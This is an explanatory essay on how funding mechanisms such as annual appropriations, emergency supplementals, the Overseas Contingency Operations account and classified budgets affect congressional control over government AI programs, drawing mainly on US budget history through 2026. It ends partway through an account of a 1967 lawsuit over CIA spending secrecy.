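# How the design of funding mechanisms shapes accountability for government AI programs

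## How a legislature controls public money

The power of the purse is a legislature's authority to decide how much a government may spend, on what, and for how long. To fund artificial intelligence, a national legislature may vote a sum for one year, pass an emergency bill, approve a secret budget that few members can read, or set money aside for a decade. A government may also lend to an AI company or buy its shares. Each of these is a funding vehicle, a legal form for public money with its own rules on approval, duration, purpose and reporting. The choice of vehicle largely determines how many control points the legislature keeps, meaning steps at which it can see, change or stop the spending.

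Two AI programs with the same goal and the same budget can therefore face very different scrutiny. Five questions bring out the difference:

- Who approved the amount?
- How tightly does the law fix the purpose?
- How long does the money last?
- What information must the agency give the legislature?
- What can anyone do if the agency misuses the money?

The ordinary annual budget is the natural benchmark for other funding mechanisms, and the United States has the fullest example. Under the US Constitution, no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency draw money for a stated purpose.

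### From request to audit

Suppose a US department wants $200 million to test frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Its officials start work about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins on October 1, according to *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (2020), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff that serves Congress. They send their request to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, which can cut it or return it with changes. A 1921 law stopped agencies from taking their requests straight to Congress. The president submits one consolidated budget, due on the first Monday in February.

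The department then submits a budget justification, a set of documents explaining each line to the legislature. Saturno and Lynch (2023) point out in *The Appropriations Process* that officials must also use these documents to account for the previous year's money. Agencies have to post the documents on their websites, where they are usually the public's best view of an unclassified program.

An authorization is a law that sets up or continues a program. It may recommend an amount, but it provides no money for programs that depend on the annual appropriations bills. An appropriation is a law that provides the money. Under House and Senate rules, the authorization should come first, but these rules only govern debate. If nobody successfully objects on the floor and Congress appropriates $200 million for a testing program that no law has authorized, the department may still spend it.

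The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each have 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee handles one bill a year. Members read agencies' budget justifications, question officials at hearings and draft the bill. The bill then needs a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature.

The AI testing program might not appear in the finished law. The basic unit of an appropriations bill is the account, often a single paragraph that gives an agency one lump sum for something as broad as "research". An accompanying explanatory statement includes tables that divide the lump sums line by line. Agencies tend to follow these tables although they are not law, and Congress can make them law by referring to them in the bill. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined seven provisions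 that did so and concluded that the allocations bound the agencies. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016), the standard manual on the subject, includes the decision.

Once the president has signed, OMB releases the money in instalments, usually quarterly, and the department delegates authority to the officials who will commit it. When one of them signs a contract with a testing laboratory, the department incurs an obligation, a legally binding commitment to spend. Payment may come months or years later. Congress controls the authority to make commitments but generally has no direct control over when payments are made. A legislature that wants to stop a project cheaply has to act before the contract is signed, because afterwards the government owes either the money or the cost of getting out of the contract.

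Auditing is the last stage of the budget process. Most agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who reports problems to the agency head and to Congress, and GAO audits programs from outside. After an account expires, the agency can still use it to pay old bills for five years, and then it closes permanently. The Congressional Research Service estimates that one fiscal year's budget takes at least two and a half calendar years from planning to execution.

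### Amount, purpose and time

Every appropriation limits an agency by amount, purpose and time. Congress added these limits gradually. In 1789 it funded the whole government with a few lump sums in a single act, and an 1809 statute required each sum to be spent only on its stated purpose. Agencies still got around the limits by spending too fast or signing contracts without the funds to honor them, and Congress felt compelled to pay. Contemporaries called these "coercive deficiencies". The Antideficiency Act, which began as a provision of 1870, forbids the practice. Officials may not spend or commit more than the appropriation, commit money before Congress has provided it, spend faster than the instalments set by the Office of Management and Budget allow, or accept voluntary services except in emergencies. In 1980 and 1981 Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti read the act to mean that an agency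 without an appropriation must stop most of its work, which is why a late budget leads to a shutdown.

An agency may not spend more than Congress appropriates, but it has much more freedom over what it spends the money on, because a lump sum covers so many activities. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held that courts may not review how an agency divides a lump sum among its activities, unless Congress has written a restriction into the statute. The limits on moving money between accounts are much stricter. In 1992 GAO reviewed the United States Information Agency's use of money from its radio construction account for a $4.6 million exhibition, which the agency had done because its salaries and expenses account had too little left. The agency called this reprogramming, but GAO disagreed because money for radio construction could not lawfully pay for an exhibition.

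Reprogramming means moving money between purposes within one account, which an agency may generally do without a new law. Moving money between accounts is a transfer, which requires a statute. Congress often insists on advance notice of reprogramming. To decide whether an agency has reprogrammed, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compares what the agency is doing with what it told Congress it would do in its budget justification. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a financial regulator, received a single lump sum for fiscal 2012, but its request had contained a line for an Office of Proceedings. GAO concluded that shifting that line to other functions would count as reprogramming. A department that describes its AI work in one vague line can therefore move money within that line without triggering a notice.

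The law requires only notice of these shifts. Some statutes used to require committee approval, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* made these vetoes invalid, and committee approval survives only as an informal arrangement. The Pentagon's own regulations call for prior approval of certain shifts, such as those above set dollar thresholds (Congressional Research Service, 2024), but the department does not regard the requirement as legally binding (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Statutes do cap transfers, but transfers can still be very large. A single $3.8 billion transfer for border barriers in fiscal 2020 used 63% of the Pentagon's combined limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Transfer and Reprogramming Authorities*.

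Grants further weaken Congress's control over what public money is used for. According to GAO, money generally stops being "appropriated" in the legal sense once an agency has paid it as a grant to a university or nonprofit. Any conditions Congress wants to place on how an outside laboratory spends federal money on AI research therefore have to be in the grant agreement.

### Why annual renewal gives leverage

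The Supreme Court remarked in *Lincoln* that an agency which ignores congressional expectations may face "grave political consequences". Those consequences depend on how soon the agency needs new money from Congress. The Constitution does not require yearly appropriations, but Congress has made them since 1789, and unless the law allows longer, an agency loses whatever it has not committed by September 30. The time an agency has to commit its money is called the period of availability. GAO describes time limits as "a fundamental means of congressional control" and reads exceptions narrowly. In 2001 the Library of Congress ran a fund with no expiry date, into which other agencies paid one-year money for library services. The Library proposed to keep the leftover money and apply it to new orders in later years. GAO rejected the proposal because the money would have been used after the year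 for which Congress had provided it.

Critics of a program with permanent funding need a new law to stop it, and the president can veto that law. With one-year funding, supporters must pass a new law each year to keep the program funded, and the money runs out if no law passes. Annual renewal also means that an official who dismisses a committee's concerns in June has to ask the same committee for funds the following spring.

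Letting funding expire is a blunt way to control spending, however. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that funding for federal agencies is due to run out on December 11, with the 12 appropriations bills unfinished. Four senators want any stopgap to bar the administration from spending appropriated funds on its war against Iran, and they can bargain for this only because the funding expires. Yet a lapse would also furlough people in agencies that have nothing to do with Iran. Congress has already let funding lapse twice this year, in January and again from February 14 to April 30, when the Department of Homeland Security had no funding. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, does not support forcing a shutdown. Auditors may have to stop work as well. During one lapse, GAO's *Appropriations Law* page carried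 a notice that the vast majority of its staff were not permitted to work.

Congress usually avoids a lapse with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, typically at last year's rate. Saturno and Lynch count only four years since fiscal 1977 in which Congress finished all its regular bills on time, most recently fiscal 1997. The House cleared the fiscal 2027 stopgap on September 1, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

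A continuing resolution carries last year's conditions forward, and most such resolutions forbid agencies to start new programs. An AI testing program in its second year would continue at last year's funding rate, but one due to start this year would have to wait unless its backers won an exception, which budget staff call an anomaly. Members still vote each year, but largely to renew old decisions without reexamining them.

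The effect is stronger when the stopgap lasts all year. The one Congress passed in March 2025 covered all 12 bills until the end of the fiscal year. Recent full-year resolutions have come without committee reports or explanatory statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025). Tables that the previous year's laws had made binding generally stayed in force, but it is unclear how far agencies followed the rest. Congress can write new tables for a full-year resolution, and it did so several times before 2007.

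### Money outside the annual bills

The yearly process of justification and voting applies to discretionary spending, which Congress provides through the regular annual appropriations bills. Other laws provide mandatory spending, which made up about 62% of federal outlays in fiscal 2019, not counting interest on the debt. For Social Security, for example, the law defines who qualifies and how much they receive, and the government pays everyone who qualifies. The committees that write the program's rules control its cost, and the Appropriations Committees have little or no say. Congress designed such programs so that recipients could count on stable payments.

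That reasoning suits a pension better than a research program. But mandatory spending isn't reserved for pensions, and Congress can use it to give an agency a one-time sum. If Congress does so through budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits Senate debate, it needs only a simple majority and avoids the bargaining that comes with a 60-vote threshold. Congress has also exempted some appropriations from its own budget limits by designating them as emergency or overseas war funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Appropriations Process* (2016) describes.

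### When an agency misuses the money

The law punishes overspending most severely. Violations of the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits it, can bring criminal penalties. Spending money for the wrong purpose or in the wrong year is also illegal, but it carries no specific penalty unless it leads to overspending, and agencies can often correct it without consequences, according to *Amount (The Antideficiency Act)*, a chapter in a handbook on appropriations law. A separate 1974 act restricts impoundment, which is the executive's refusal or delay in spending money Congress has provided.

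Most unwise spending is legal. GAO compares an agency's discretion to a circle. Auditors may criticize a decision inside the circle, but only a decision outside it is illegal. In one audit, GAO found that a Coast Guard employee had used a government card to buy beer-brewing equipment and ingredients, and had brewed 532 bottles on duty for official social functions. GAO called this "short of prudent use of taxpayer dollars" and reached no conclusion on whether it was legal. A weak AI evaluation contract would probably be open to criticism but legal. The remedies for such spending are a critical report, a hearing and a smaller appropriation the next year. The smaller appropriation is the most effective, but a program that doesn't depend on next year's appropriations bill avoids it.

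### Parliamentary systems and the American record

Parliamentary systems work differently. In the United Kingdom, only ministers may propose spending, and the House of Commons, where they normally have a majority, almost always approves their requests, called Estimates, unchanged. Defeat on the budget would threaten the government's survival, not just close some offices, so the annual vote gives an ordinary member little bargaining power over a single program. Much of the serious scrutiny comes afterwards, from the National Audit Office and the Commons' Public Accounts Committee. The American habit of separating money bills from policy bills probably has British and colonial roots, but Congress went on to bargain with the executive over individual lines, and much of that bargaining is in writing. The justifications, committee tables, GAO rulings and Congressional Research Service histories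 give the United States the best-documented record of what happens when a government changes how it pays for something, so most of the evidence on funding vehicles is American.

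## Emergency supplementals and the Overseas Contingency Operations account

A supplemental appropriation is money that Congress adds during the year, outside the regular bills. Congress passed its first in 1818, and it needs them because officials who write a budget eighteen months ahead cannot plan for a war or a hurricane. A supplemental would be the obvious way for a government to fund a quick response to a serious AI incident. The American experience with supplementals comes mostly from wars. For most of the twentieth century, Congress used them at the start of a conflict and then moved the cost into the base budget, the Pentagon's regular annual funding. After 2001, it kept war money separate for two decades.

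### What counts as an emergency

Supplementals attract agencies and legislators because they are fast and because emergency money is exempt from some spending limits. When Congress capped discretionary spending in 1990, and when it reinstated caps in 2011, it allowed money designated as emergency spending to exceed them. Emergency money is also exempt from the limits in Congress's annual budget resolutions.

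The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires an emergency need to be "unanticipated", meaning sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary. A government program that buys computing power and pays AI specialists every year would struggle to pass as temporary. But the act does not specify which activities qualify, according to *Overseas Contingency Operations Funding*, a Congressional Research Service history of war funding since 2001, so any discretionary money that Congress and the president agree to call an emergency is effectively exempt from the act's spending limits.

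Both have to agree, and in a set order. Congress designates the money in the text of the law, account by account. The president must then designate it as well, and until he does, the agency cannot spend it. The wording takes up very little room. In a 2018 act Congress gave the Army's operation and maintenance account an extra $20.11 million for the consequences of three hurricanes, and one clause at the end of the sentence lifted the sum out of the caps. The Congressional Budget Office's *Funding for Overseas Contingency Operations and Its Impact on Defense Spending* (2018) reproduces the sentence. (The office makes budget estimates for Congress and is separate from the president's Office of Management and Budget.)

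Nobody outside these two branches checks whether the need was unforeseen. In budget agreements of 1987 and 1989, the president and congressional leaders promised to limit supplementals to "dire emergencies", but they created no mechanism to enforce the promise. In the Senate, budget resolutions typically let any senator object to an emergency designation, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes. But most spending bills already need 60 votes to end debate, so a bill that can pass can usually survive the objection. The double designation lets the president block emergency money that Congress wants, but it does little to limit spending when both want to spend, as they usually do in a war.

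### How Korea and Vietnam moved into the ordinary budget

For fifty years the weak test did not matter much, because Congress and the Pentagon mostly used emergency money as temporary funding until the base budget could cover a war's costs. In 1951, a year into the Korean War, Congress gave the Pentagon $32.8 billion in supplementals, about $271 billion in 2019 prices. In 1952 it gave $1.4 billion, and in 1953 it gave no supplemental war money. The war's costs had moved into the base budget, which made up nearly all of the Pentagon's total budget in 1952, even as that total rose from $391 billion to $476 billion in 2019 prices.

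Funding for the Vietnam War took longer to move into the base budget. Money outside the base budget peaked at $74 billion in 1966 (in 2019 prices), fell to $24 billion in 1968 and $14 billion in 1969, and reached zero in 1970. The Pentagon expected a long war and tried to pay for it within its normal limits, partly by reprogramming money from other purposes. Some historians argue that this hurt the rest of the force, because commanders sent trained people and munitions from Europe to Vietnam. Congress could still follow what the war cost, and the Congressional Budget Office cites Vietnam as evidence that legislators can oversee a war without a separate budget for it.

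In the 1990s, supplementals paid for smaller operations, including peacekeeping in Bosnia and patrols over Iraq, until 1996. Congress then compromised by creating the Overseas Contingency Operations Transfer Fund in the regular defense bill for 1997. Congress put money into the fund in advance, and the Pentagon moved it to the accounts that needed it and had to document how it was used. By 2002 the operations had become predictable enough for the base budget to absorb them completely. A legislature worried about AI incidents could copy this arrangement fairly directly by including a reserve in the ordinary bill and requiring a report on each withdrawal.

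The table shows how much of the Pentagon's funding came from outside the base budget at the height of each conflict, and what happened afterwards. The last figure comes from the Congressional Research Service and the others from the Congressional Budget Office.

| Conflict | Peak share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | More than two-thirds (1951) | None (1953) |
| Vietnam | 19% (1966) | None (1970) |
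| Persian Gulf | 16% (1991) | 3% or less for the rest of the decade |
| Afghanistan and Iraq | 28% (2007 and 2008) | 10% (2019) |

### From emergency bills to a second budget

The first supplementals after September 11, 2001 followed the old pattern. The Bush administration said publicly that the fighting would be short, so Congress had reason to treat the costs as temporary, and it generally passed the requests as they came. The money mainly paid for fuel, food, transport and other daily costs. But a new supplemental followed every year until fiscal 2010, when American troops had been in Afghanistan for more than eight years.

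War funding also shifted toward major equipment, such as trucks, radios and aircraft, which made up 8% of it in 2004 and 23% in 2005. In October 2006 the Pentagon's leaders widened their own rules to let war funding pay for better equipment as well as repairs, and for manning and training units before they deployed. Some of these purchases created commitments that would last for decades. Yet the Pentagon gave Congress no multiyear projection of the wars' cost, arguing that it depended on military success and that nobody could forecast that.

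The Obama administration replaced "Global War on Terror" with "Overseas Contingency Operations", or OCO, and from the fiscal 2011 cycle it stopped asking for war supplementals. It sent its war requests with the regular budget instead, in effect admitting that the costs were predictable. Under the precedent of Korea and Vietnam, the next step was to merge the war and regular budgets.

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 created an incentive to put spending in the OCO account. It capped defense and nondefense discretionary spending for fiscal 2012 through 2021, with automatic cuts, known as sequestration, if Congress exceeded the caps. It also created a new exemption from the caps for OCO money. Congress and the president had to designate the money, as they did for emergencies, but the need did not have to be sudden or unforeseen, and the act did not limit the amount.

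The Overseas Contingency Operations account was worse for accountability than a run of supplementals. A supplemental at least makes members of Congress vote on a separate sum at a separate time, and somebody has to explain why the regular budget wasn't enough. After 2011, war money passed as part of the large annual bills but stayed exempt from the spending caps.

Pentagon and White House officials soon became open about using the exemption for ordinary spending. A 2015 budget deal set OCO targets higher than the Pentagon needed for operations, and the department asked to spend the difference on base-budget needs. In March 2017 the new Trump administration asked for an extra $31 billion, with $26 billion for the base budget and $5 billion for OCO. Congress provided about half of the total and designated all of that money as OCO. By the Congressional Budget Office's count, 22% of that year's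 OCO money went to base-budget needs.

The clearest evidence comes from February 2018. Congress raised the budget caps on February 9. On February 12 the administration submitted its fiscal 2019 budget with $89 billion of defense OCO, and the same day it amended the budget to move $20 billion of that into the base budget, along with all $12 billion of its OCO request for diplomacy and foreign aid. Conditions in Afghanistan and Iraq had not changed over that weekend, but the higher caps had made the OCO label unnecessary.

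A year later, with the caps set to tighten again, the administration reversed course and asked for nearly $165 billion of defense OCO for fiscal 2020, more than double the year before. The Pentagon assigned $97.9 billion of this, or 59%, to base requirements and only $25.4 billion to direct war costs. Russell Vought, then acting head of the Office of Management and Budget, defended the plan by blaming Democrats' demands for social spending. "Fiscal conservatives may feel uncomfortable using OCO in this way," he wrote. Adam Smith, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, called it "fake OCO". Congress rejected the plan. It raised the defense cap by $90.3 billion, its largest increase to date, and set an OCO target of $71.5 billion.

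### Measuring the account

The Congressional Research Service counts $2 trillion in funding designated as emergency or OCO between fiscal 2001 and 2019 for the response to the September 11 attacks and related foreign affairs, excluding domestic disaster relief. About $1.8 trillion of this went to the Pentagon, making up 17% of the department's discretionary funding over the period, compared with 6% during the Vietnam War. The Congressional Budget Office separately estimates the share at about 20% for 2001 to 2018, up from an average of about 2% from 1970 to 2000.

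The gap between the Congressional Research Service's 17% and the Congressional Budget Office's 20% is smaller than it looks. The Budget Office counts all "nonbase" funding, meaning everything outside the base-budget plan, including hurricane relief and responses to epidemics. But about 98% of this was war money, so the wider definition adds less than half a percentage point. The Budget Office's period also ends a year earlier, which leaves out 2019, when the OCO share was only 10%. Removing 2019 from the Research Service's totals raises its result to about 17.5%. Rounding probably accounts for most of the remaining gap, because the Budget Office gives its figure only as "about 20 percent". Both offices put the peak at 28%. Their dollar totals differ mainly because only one adjusts for inflation.

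The 6% and 2% figures are also consistent. The 6% covers the Vietnam War, whose early years relied on supplementals, while the 2% average starts in 1970, by which time the base budget had fully absorbed the war's cost.

It is harder to say how much of the money had little to do with fighting. The Congressional Budget Office counted spending as "enduring" if it paid for an activity that would have continued in peacetime, if it bought equipment or buildings that would also need money in peacetime, or if Congress had provided it expressly for base needs. By this definition, an average of $53 billion of OCO money a year, in 2019 prices, went to enduring activities between 2006 and 2018. For the 2019 request, the office put the figure at $47 billion, about 68% of the total.

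The Pentagon classed $68 billion of its OCO funding for 2015 through 2019, or 19%, as separate from the operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, a much lower figure than the Congressional Budget Office's. The difference depends on how to classify headquarters, bases and supply lines across the Middle East, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to outlast the wars and the Pentagon counts as a cost of them. Both positions are reasonable, but Congress cannot tell what a war costs from a budget in which the classification of roughly $30 billion a year is open to dispute.

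Troop numbers also suggest that ordinary spending moved into the OCO account, though the evidence depends on which troops are counted. Between 2008 and 2019 the number of American troops in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria fell by 90%, from 187,000 to about 18,000, while OCO funding fell by 63%. The Pentagon explains the gap by saying that infrastructure costs are fixed and that many support troops work outside the war zones. With those troops included, the total fell by 68% from 2009, close to the drop in funding. But fixed costs in Afghanistan alone held at about $7 billion a year from 2005 to 2013 and then rose to about $32 billion. Other analysts concluded from this that some $25 billion a year of ordinary spending had moved into the Afghanistan budget to get around the caps.

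The Pentagon left OCO spending out of its long-term plans because that spending was supposed to be temporary, so the plans understated future defense costs. Members of Congress who looked at the base budget saw too low a figure for defense spending and had no official forecast of the rest. The department did not include placeholders for future OCO spending until its amended 2019 budget, seventeen years after the first war began.

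A government that started an AI program with emergency money would probably run into the same trouble. A testing laboratory would still need staff and computing power after the emergency, but the agency would not have planned for its running costs. Officials would then have to ask for another emergency bill or find the money in the regular budget.

### Why the 2010 criteria failed

The executive branch did try to limit what counted as an operation's cost. Since the 1990s, the Pentagon's financial regulations had defined that cost as only what the department would not otherwise have spent, which excluded ordinary pay and planned modernization. In September 2010 the Office of Management and Budget, working with the Pentagon, issued criteria for OCO requests. These covered items such as replacing equipment lost in combat, replenishing munitions, building facilities in the theater of operations,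 and moving people and supplies there.

On paper, the criteria ruled out most of the later misuse of the account. But they applied only to the Pentagon's requests, and the office that wrote them belonged to the same administration that was making those requests. Congress could designate any spending as OCO, so the criteria did not apply in 2017 when it put the administration's base-budget request into the account.

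The guidelines for OCO requests were also out of date by January 2017, when the Government Accountability Office found them too narrow for what the Pentagon was requesting. They did not mention Syria or Libya, where the Pentagon had begun operations, or the program to deter Russia in Europe. They also did not cover requests unrelated to any operation, which had become a regular part of the budget. Congress ordered the Pentagon to update its guidelines in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018. The largest request for base budget money in OCO came afterwards, in the budget for fiscal 2020.

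Even careful criteria leave hard cases. When the Pentagon used OCO money to buy F-35 fighters, one critic objected that there was "no pretense that it has anything to do with the region." Defenders replied that the wars were wearing out aircraft that manufacturers no longer made, so the military had to replace them with newer ones. Both claims could be true. After 2011, the people who decided whether such purchases qualified were the ones who gained when they did.

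OCO funding spread faster where there were no criteria for its use. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid, began formally requesting it for fiscal 2012, at first for "extraordinary and temporary costs" in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan. No statute ever permanently defined what their OCO money was for. Congress provided more of it than the administration requested every year through 2019, and allowed its use in more countries. The share of the international affairs budget designated as OCO rose from about 21% in 2012 to nearly 36% in 2017. In 2019 Nita Lowey, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, described $8 billion of it as money "for base requirements that would otherwise go unfunded."

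A separate account might still have been useful if it had let Congress track war spending. The Pentagon sent quarterly Cost of War reports, but officials limited their distribution, and readers had difficulty matching them to the budget justifications. Later reports do not appear to mention three classified operations that began in 2018. The department also requested war money separately but did not keep separate records of how it was spent, so the Congressional Budget Office found it hard to tell OCO spending from base spending in the Pentagon's data.

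### The case for OCO

Defenders of the account had good arguments for funding wars separately. Nobody knows at the start of a conflict what it will cost, and a separate appropriation gets money to the troops without waiting for the next budget cycle. Keeping war costs apart also protects the rest of the force. A merged budget can lead to trade-offs like those of the Vietnam years, when the Pentagon thinned out its forces in Europe.

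The need for speed is a strong argument for emergency funding, but only for the first year or two of a war. Congress quickly passed huge sums for Korea and had the war in the base budget the following year. By 2011, the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had gone on long enough that the administration had stopped requesting supplementals.

Protecting readiness is a better argument for a lasting separate account, but the protection did not work as its supporters described. Ordinary programs received money from the war account, which helped readiness in the short run but left those programs dependent on a designation that Congress had to renew every year.

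After 2011, defenders of the OCO account relied most on the argument that it was a safety valve for the budget caps. The caps had come out of a fight over the national debt, and many in the Pentagon thought them too low to carry out the country's strategy. James Mattis, defense secretary under Trump, said that the 2018 National Defense Strategy would not be sustainable if the caps for 2020 and 2021 took effect. Budgets also came late, and from 2010 the department spent an average of 119 days a year under continuing resolutions. Given these constraints, officials who used OCO to keep programs running acted sensibly.

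This is a fair defense of the officials but a weak defense of the account. If the caps were too low, Congress could raise them, and it did so repeatedly. Raising a cap is an open decision about a specific amount, which members have to defend against people who want the money for something else. OCO let Congress exceed the caps while leaving them in place. Mick Mulvaney called the account a "slush fund" while he was the Trump administration's budget director.

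### After OCO: the Ukraine bills

The caps expired at the end of fiscal 2021, and the OCO designation ended with them. The Biden administration's first budget, for fiscal 2022, put war costs into the base request. Reformers probably wouldn't have managed this while the caps were in force. The Obama administration had planned to move the enduring costs back into the base budget by 2020, but had warned that it couldn't do so if the caps stayed at their lowest levels. Those costs were still in the OCO account when the caps expired.

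Emergency supplementals returned almost at once. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Congress passed five of them by April 2024, all with emergency designations and together worth about $175 billion. OCO had already funded some military aid for Ukraine, in much smaller amounts. The emergency was easy to justify at first, but by the last bill the war was more than two years old, and its needs were about as foreseeable as those of the war in Afghanistan had been in 2004. Congress had also set new spending caps for fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the emergency designation once again allowed spending above the caps.

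Unlike OCO funding, each Ukraine bill required a new vote on a named purpose, which opponents could use to hold up the money. The Biden administration requested the last large package in October 2023, and House Republican leaders did not bring it to the floor until April 2024. Supporters of Ukraine thought the delay did serious harm on the battlefield. The delay also showed how Congress can control an emergency bill when a majority is unwilling to pass it automatically. A program that depends on such bills is under tighter control than OCO ever was, but its managers have much less reliable funding.

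### The Iran war request of June 2026

Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. On June 24, Vought, now director of the Office of Management and Budget, asked Congress for $87.6 billion in supplemental funding. The office's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) and its tables show how little an administration can offer in support of such a request.

Most of the money, $67.1 billion, was for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The budget office covered this in one paragraph, divided into ten lines. The largest were $21 billion for munitions, $17.3 billion for operational costs and $12.1 billion for "other classified programs". The line closest to AI was $5.1 billion for "Cybersecurity and Autonomy", which the budget office did not explain further. In the same table, it justified $300 million of elevator repairs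 in federal buildings at some length, including possible tie-ins with fire alarms and emergency generators.

The request also included items unrelated to Iran, among them $11.1 billion for farmers, $1 billion for Penn Station in New York, $1 billion for the pensions of former Delphi workers and changes to the rules on hemp. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tries to separate the war costs from the rest. It divides the ten Pentagon lines, with some acknowledged guesswork, so that the war costs match the $30 billion Vought had given. It does not assign the cybersecurity and autonomy line to any one category because the line is too broad.

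The administration had already requested $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, including $54.6 billion for a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) that the letter was not detailed enough to show whether any of the supplemental duplicated that request. Several members of the House defense appropriations subcommittee reportedly asked for more detail at a closed hearing on July 1. They may have received it, possibly in classified form, but the only detail available to the public was ten labels.

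Supporters of military AI were also dissatisfied with the request. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that it held no dedicated money for the AI software that two presidential directives had called for that month, and he wants Congress to add an explicit line. Adam Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from this spending. But an overseer would want a named line too, since an agency can move money unnoticed within a vague one.

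Congress did not pass the request in the weeks that followed. House Republicans tried to bypass Democrats through budget reconciliation, and on July 22 the House approved a $95 billion budget plan by 216 votes to 214, with $60 billion for the Pentagon (Ynet, *House Republicans pass $95 billion Iran war budget package*, 2026). Jodey Arrington, chairman of the House Budget Committee, promised "just bullets and bombs to finish the job", but the plan also included $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion for changes to voting law. Senate Republicans were already doubtful, and the chamber's defense hawks thought the plan much too small (Sivak and Touchberry, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*, 2026). By mid-August Congress had not enacted regular defense funding for fiscal 2027 either (Daniels, *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*,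 2026).

In November, Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers of Congress, but they still had until January to pass legislation on their own. Trump wanted $350 billion in extra defense money. *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported that hours of meetings had failed to produce a plan and that budget hawks were unlikely to support so large a sum.

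That left the stopgap bill, due by December 11, which the Senate cannot pass without Democratic votes. Democrats propose to bar war money until Congress authorizes force against Iran, while still allowing defensive operations. Rainey (2026) reports in *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* that, under the draft, they would accept billions of dollars to rebuild weapons stocks in return. On December 5 the two sides were still negotiating, along with White House officials, and the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, hoped to finish over the weekend.

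The administration's need for munitions has given its opponents leverage over the war in Iran, which Congress had spent months failing to stop by other means. "To use the power of the purse to stop a war is unusual," Senator Tim Kaine, a sponsor of the proposed restriction, told ABC News (*Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran*, 2026). Even a deal may have little effect, because Trump has repeatedly called the war defensive, and Democrats concede that his administration could try to get around the restriction. To help detect this, the draft would require the administration to notify Congress within three days of any defensive operation.

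## Classified budgets

The Iran war request included a public figure for its "other classified programs". For most secret intelligence spending, the government publishes only two totals a year. A classified budget is still law, and committees review it before both chambers vote. But the few people who read it may not discuss it with anyone who lacks clearance, so an agency that answers a question badly faces criticism from only a handful of people.

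### How Congress approves secret money

The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets the CIA receive money from other agencies, with the approval of the president's budget office, regardless of the laws that otherwise restrict transfers. Congress can therefore appropriate money to a military account for the CIA to spend. The act also frees the agency from the ordinary rules on government spending. For confidential spending, the director signs a certificate stating the amount, and the law treats that certificate as a full receipt, so an outside auditor cannot insist on knowing what the money bought.

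Most intelligence money passes through the defense appropriations bill, much of it in accounts whose titles do not mention spying. This hides how much each spy agency gets and inflates the public figures for those accounts, so a researcher who studies Air Force procurement may unknowingly be partly studying another agency's spending.

The real amounts are in a classified annex, the secret part of a budget law or report. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the public bill refers to a secret table of amounts, the classified schedule of authorizations, which gives the table the force of law. The committee sends the annex to the president and the Appropriations Committees, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules.

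On paper, classified budgets bind agencies more tightly than the ordinary budget does, since the tables that divide an ordinary lump sum are usually only guidance. A 1985 law also forbids agencies to spend money on intelligence activities that Congress has not specifically authorized. Most domestic programs face no such requirement, although Congress has often met it for intelligence activities with a single sentence in an appropriations act.

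Objecting to something in the annex is much harder. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden filed two amendments to the annex about activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and the committee upheld his ruling by 9 votes to 8. Wyden, who had served on the committee for more than 25 years, could not recall it ever refusing to consider an amendment to the annex before. He and Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, but their published explanation could mention only "deep concerns" about activities they did not name, whereas a senator who loses an ordinary budget vote can take the details to the press.

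The Pentagon restricts some classified work further through special access programs, which only people on a program's own list may know about, whatever their clearance. Under a 1987 law, the Pentagon must report each program's requested funding every year to the House and Senate committees on armed services and appropriations, and must give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. The defense secretary may waive parts of the annual report if he judges that including them would harm national security. For these "waived" programs, only the chair and senior minority member of each committee receive the information, which makes eight people, or twelve if the appropriators' defense subcommittees count separately.

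Special access rules can also split a subject between committees. In its 2026 report, the Senate committee complained that "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs "impede oversight" of work in space. It plans to continue an annual briefing at which officials must present everything.

### The taxpayer who asked for the accounts

The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of public money. In 1967 William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, asked the government for it. The Treasury statement he received included nothing about the CIA's spending, so he sued, arguing that the secrecy provisions of the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 were unconstitutional.

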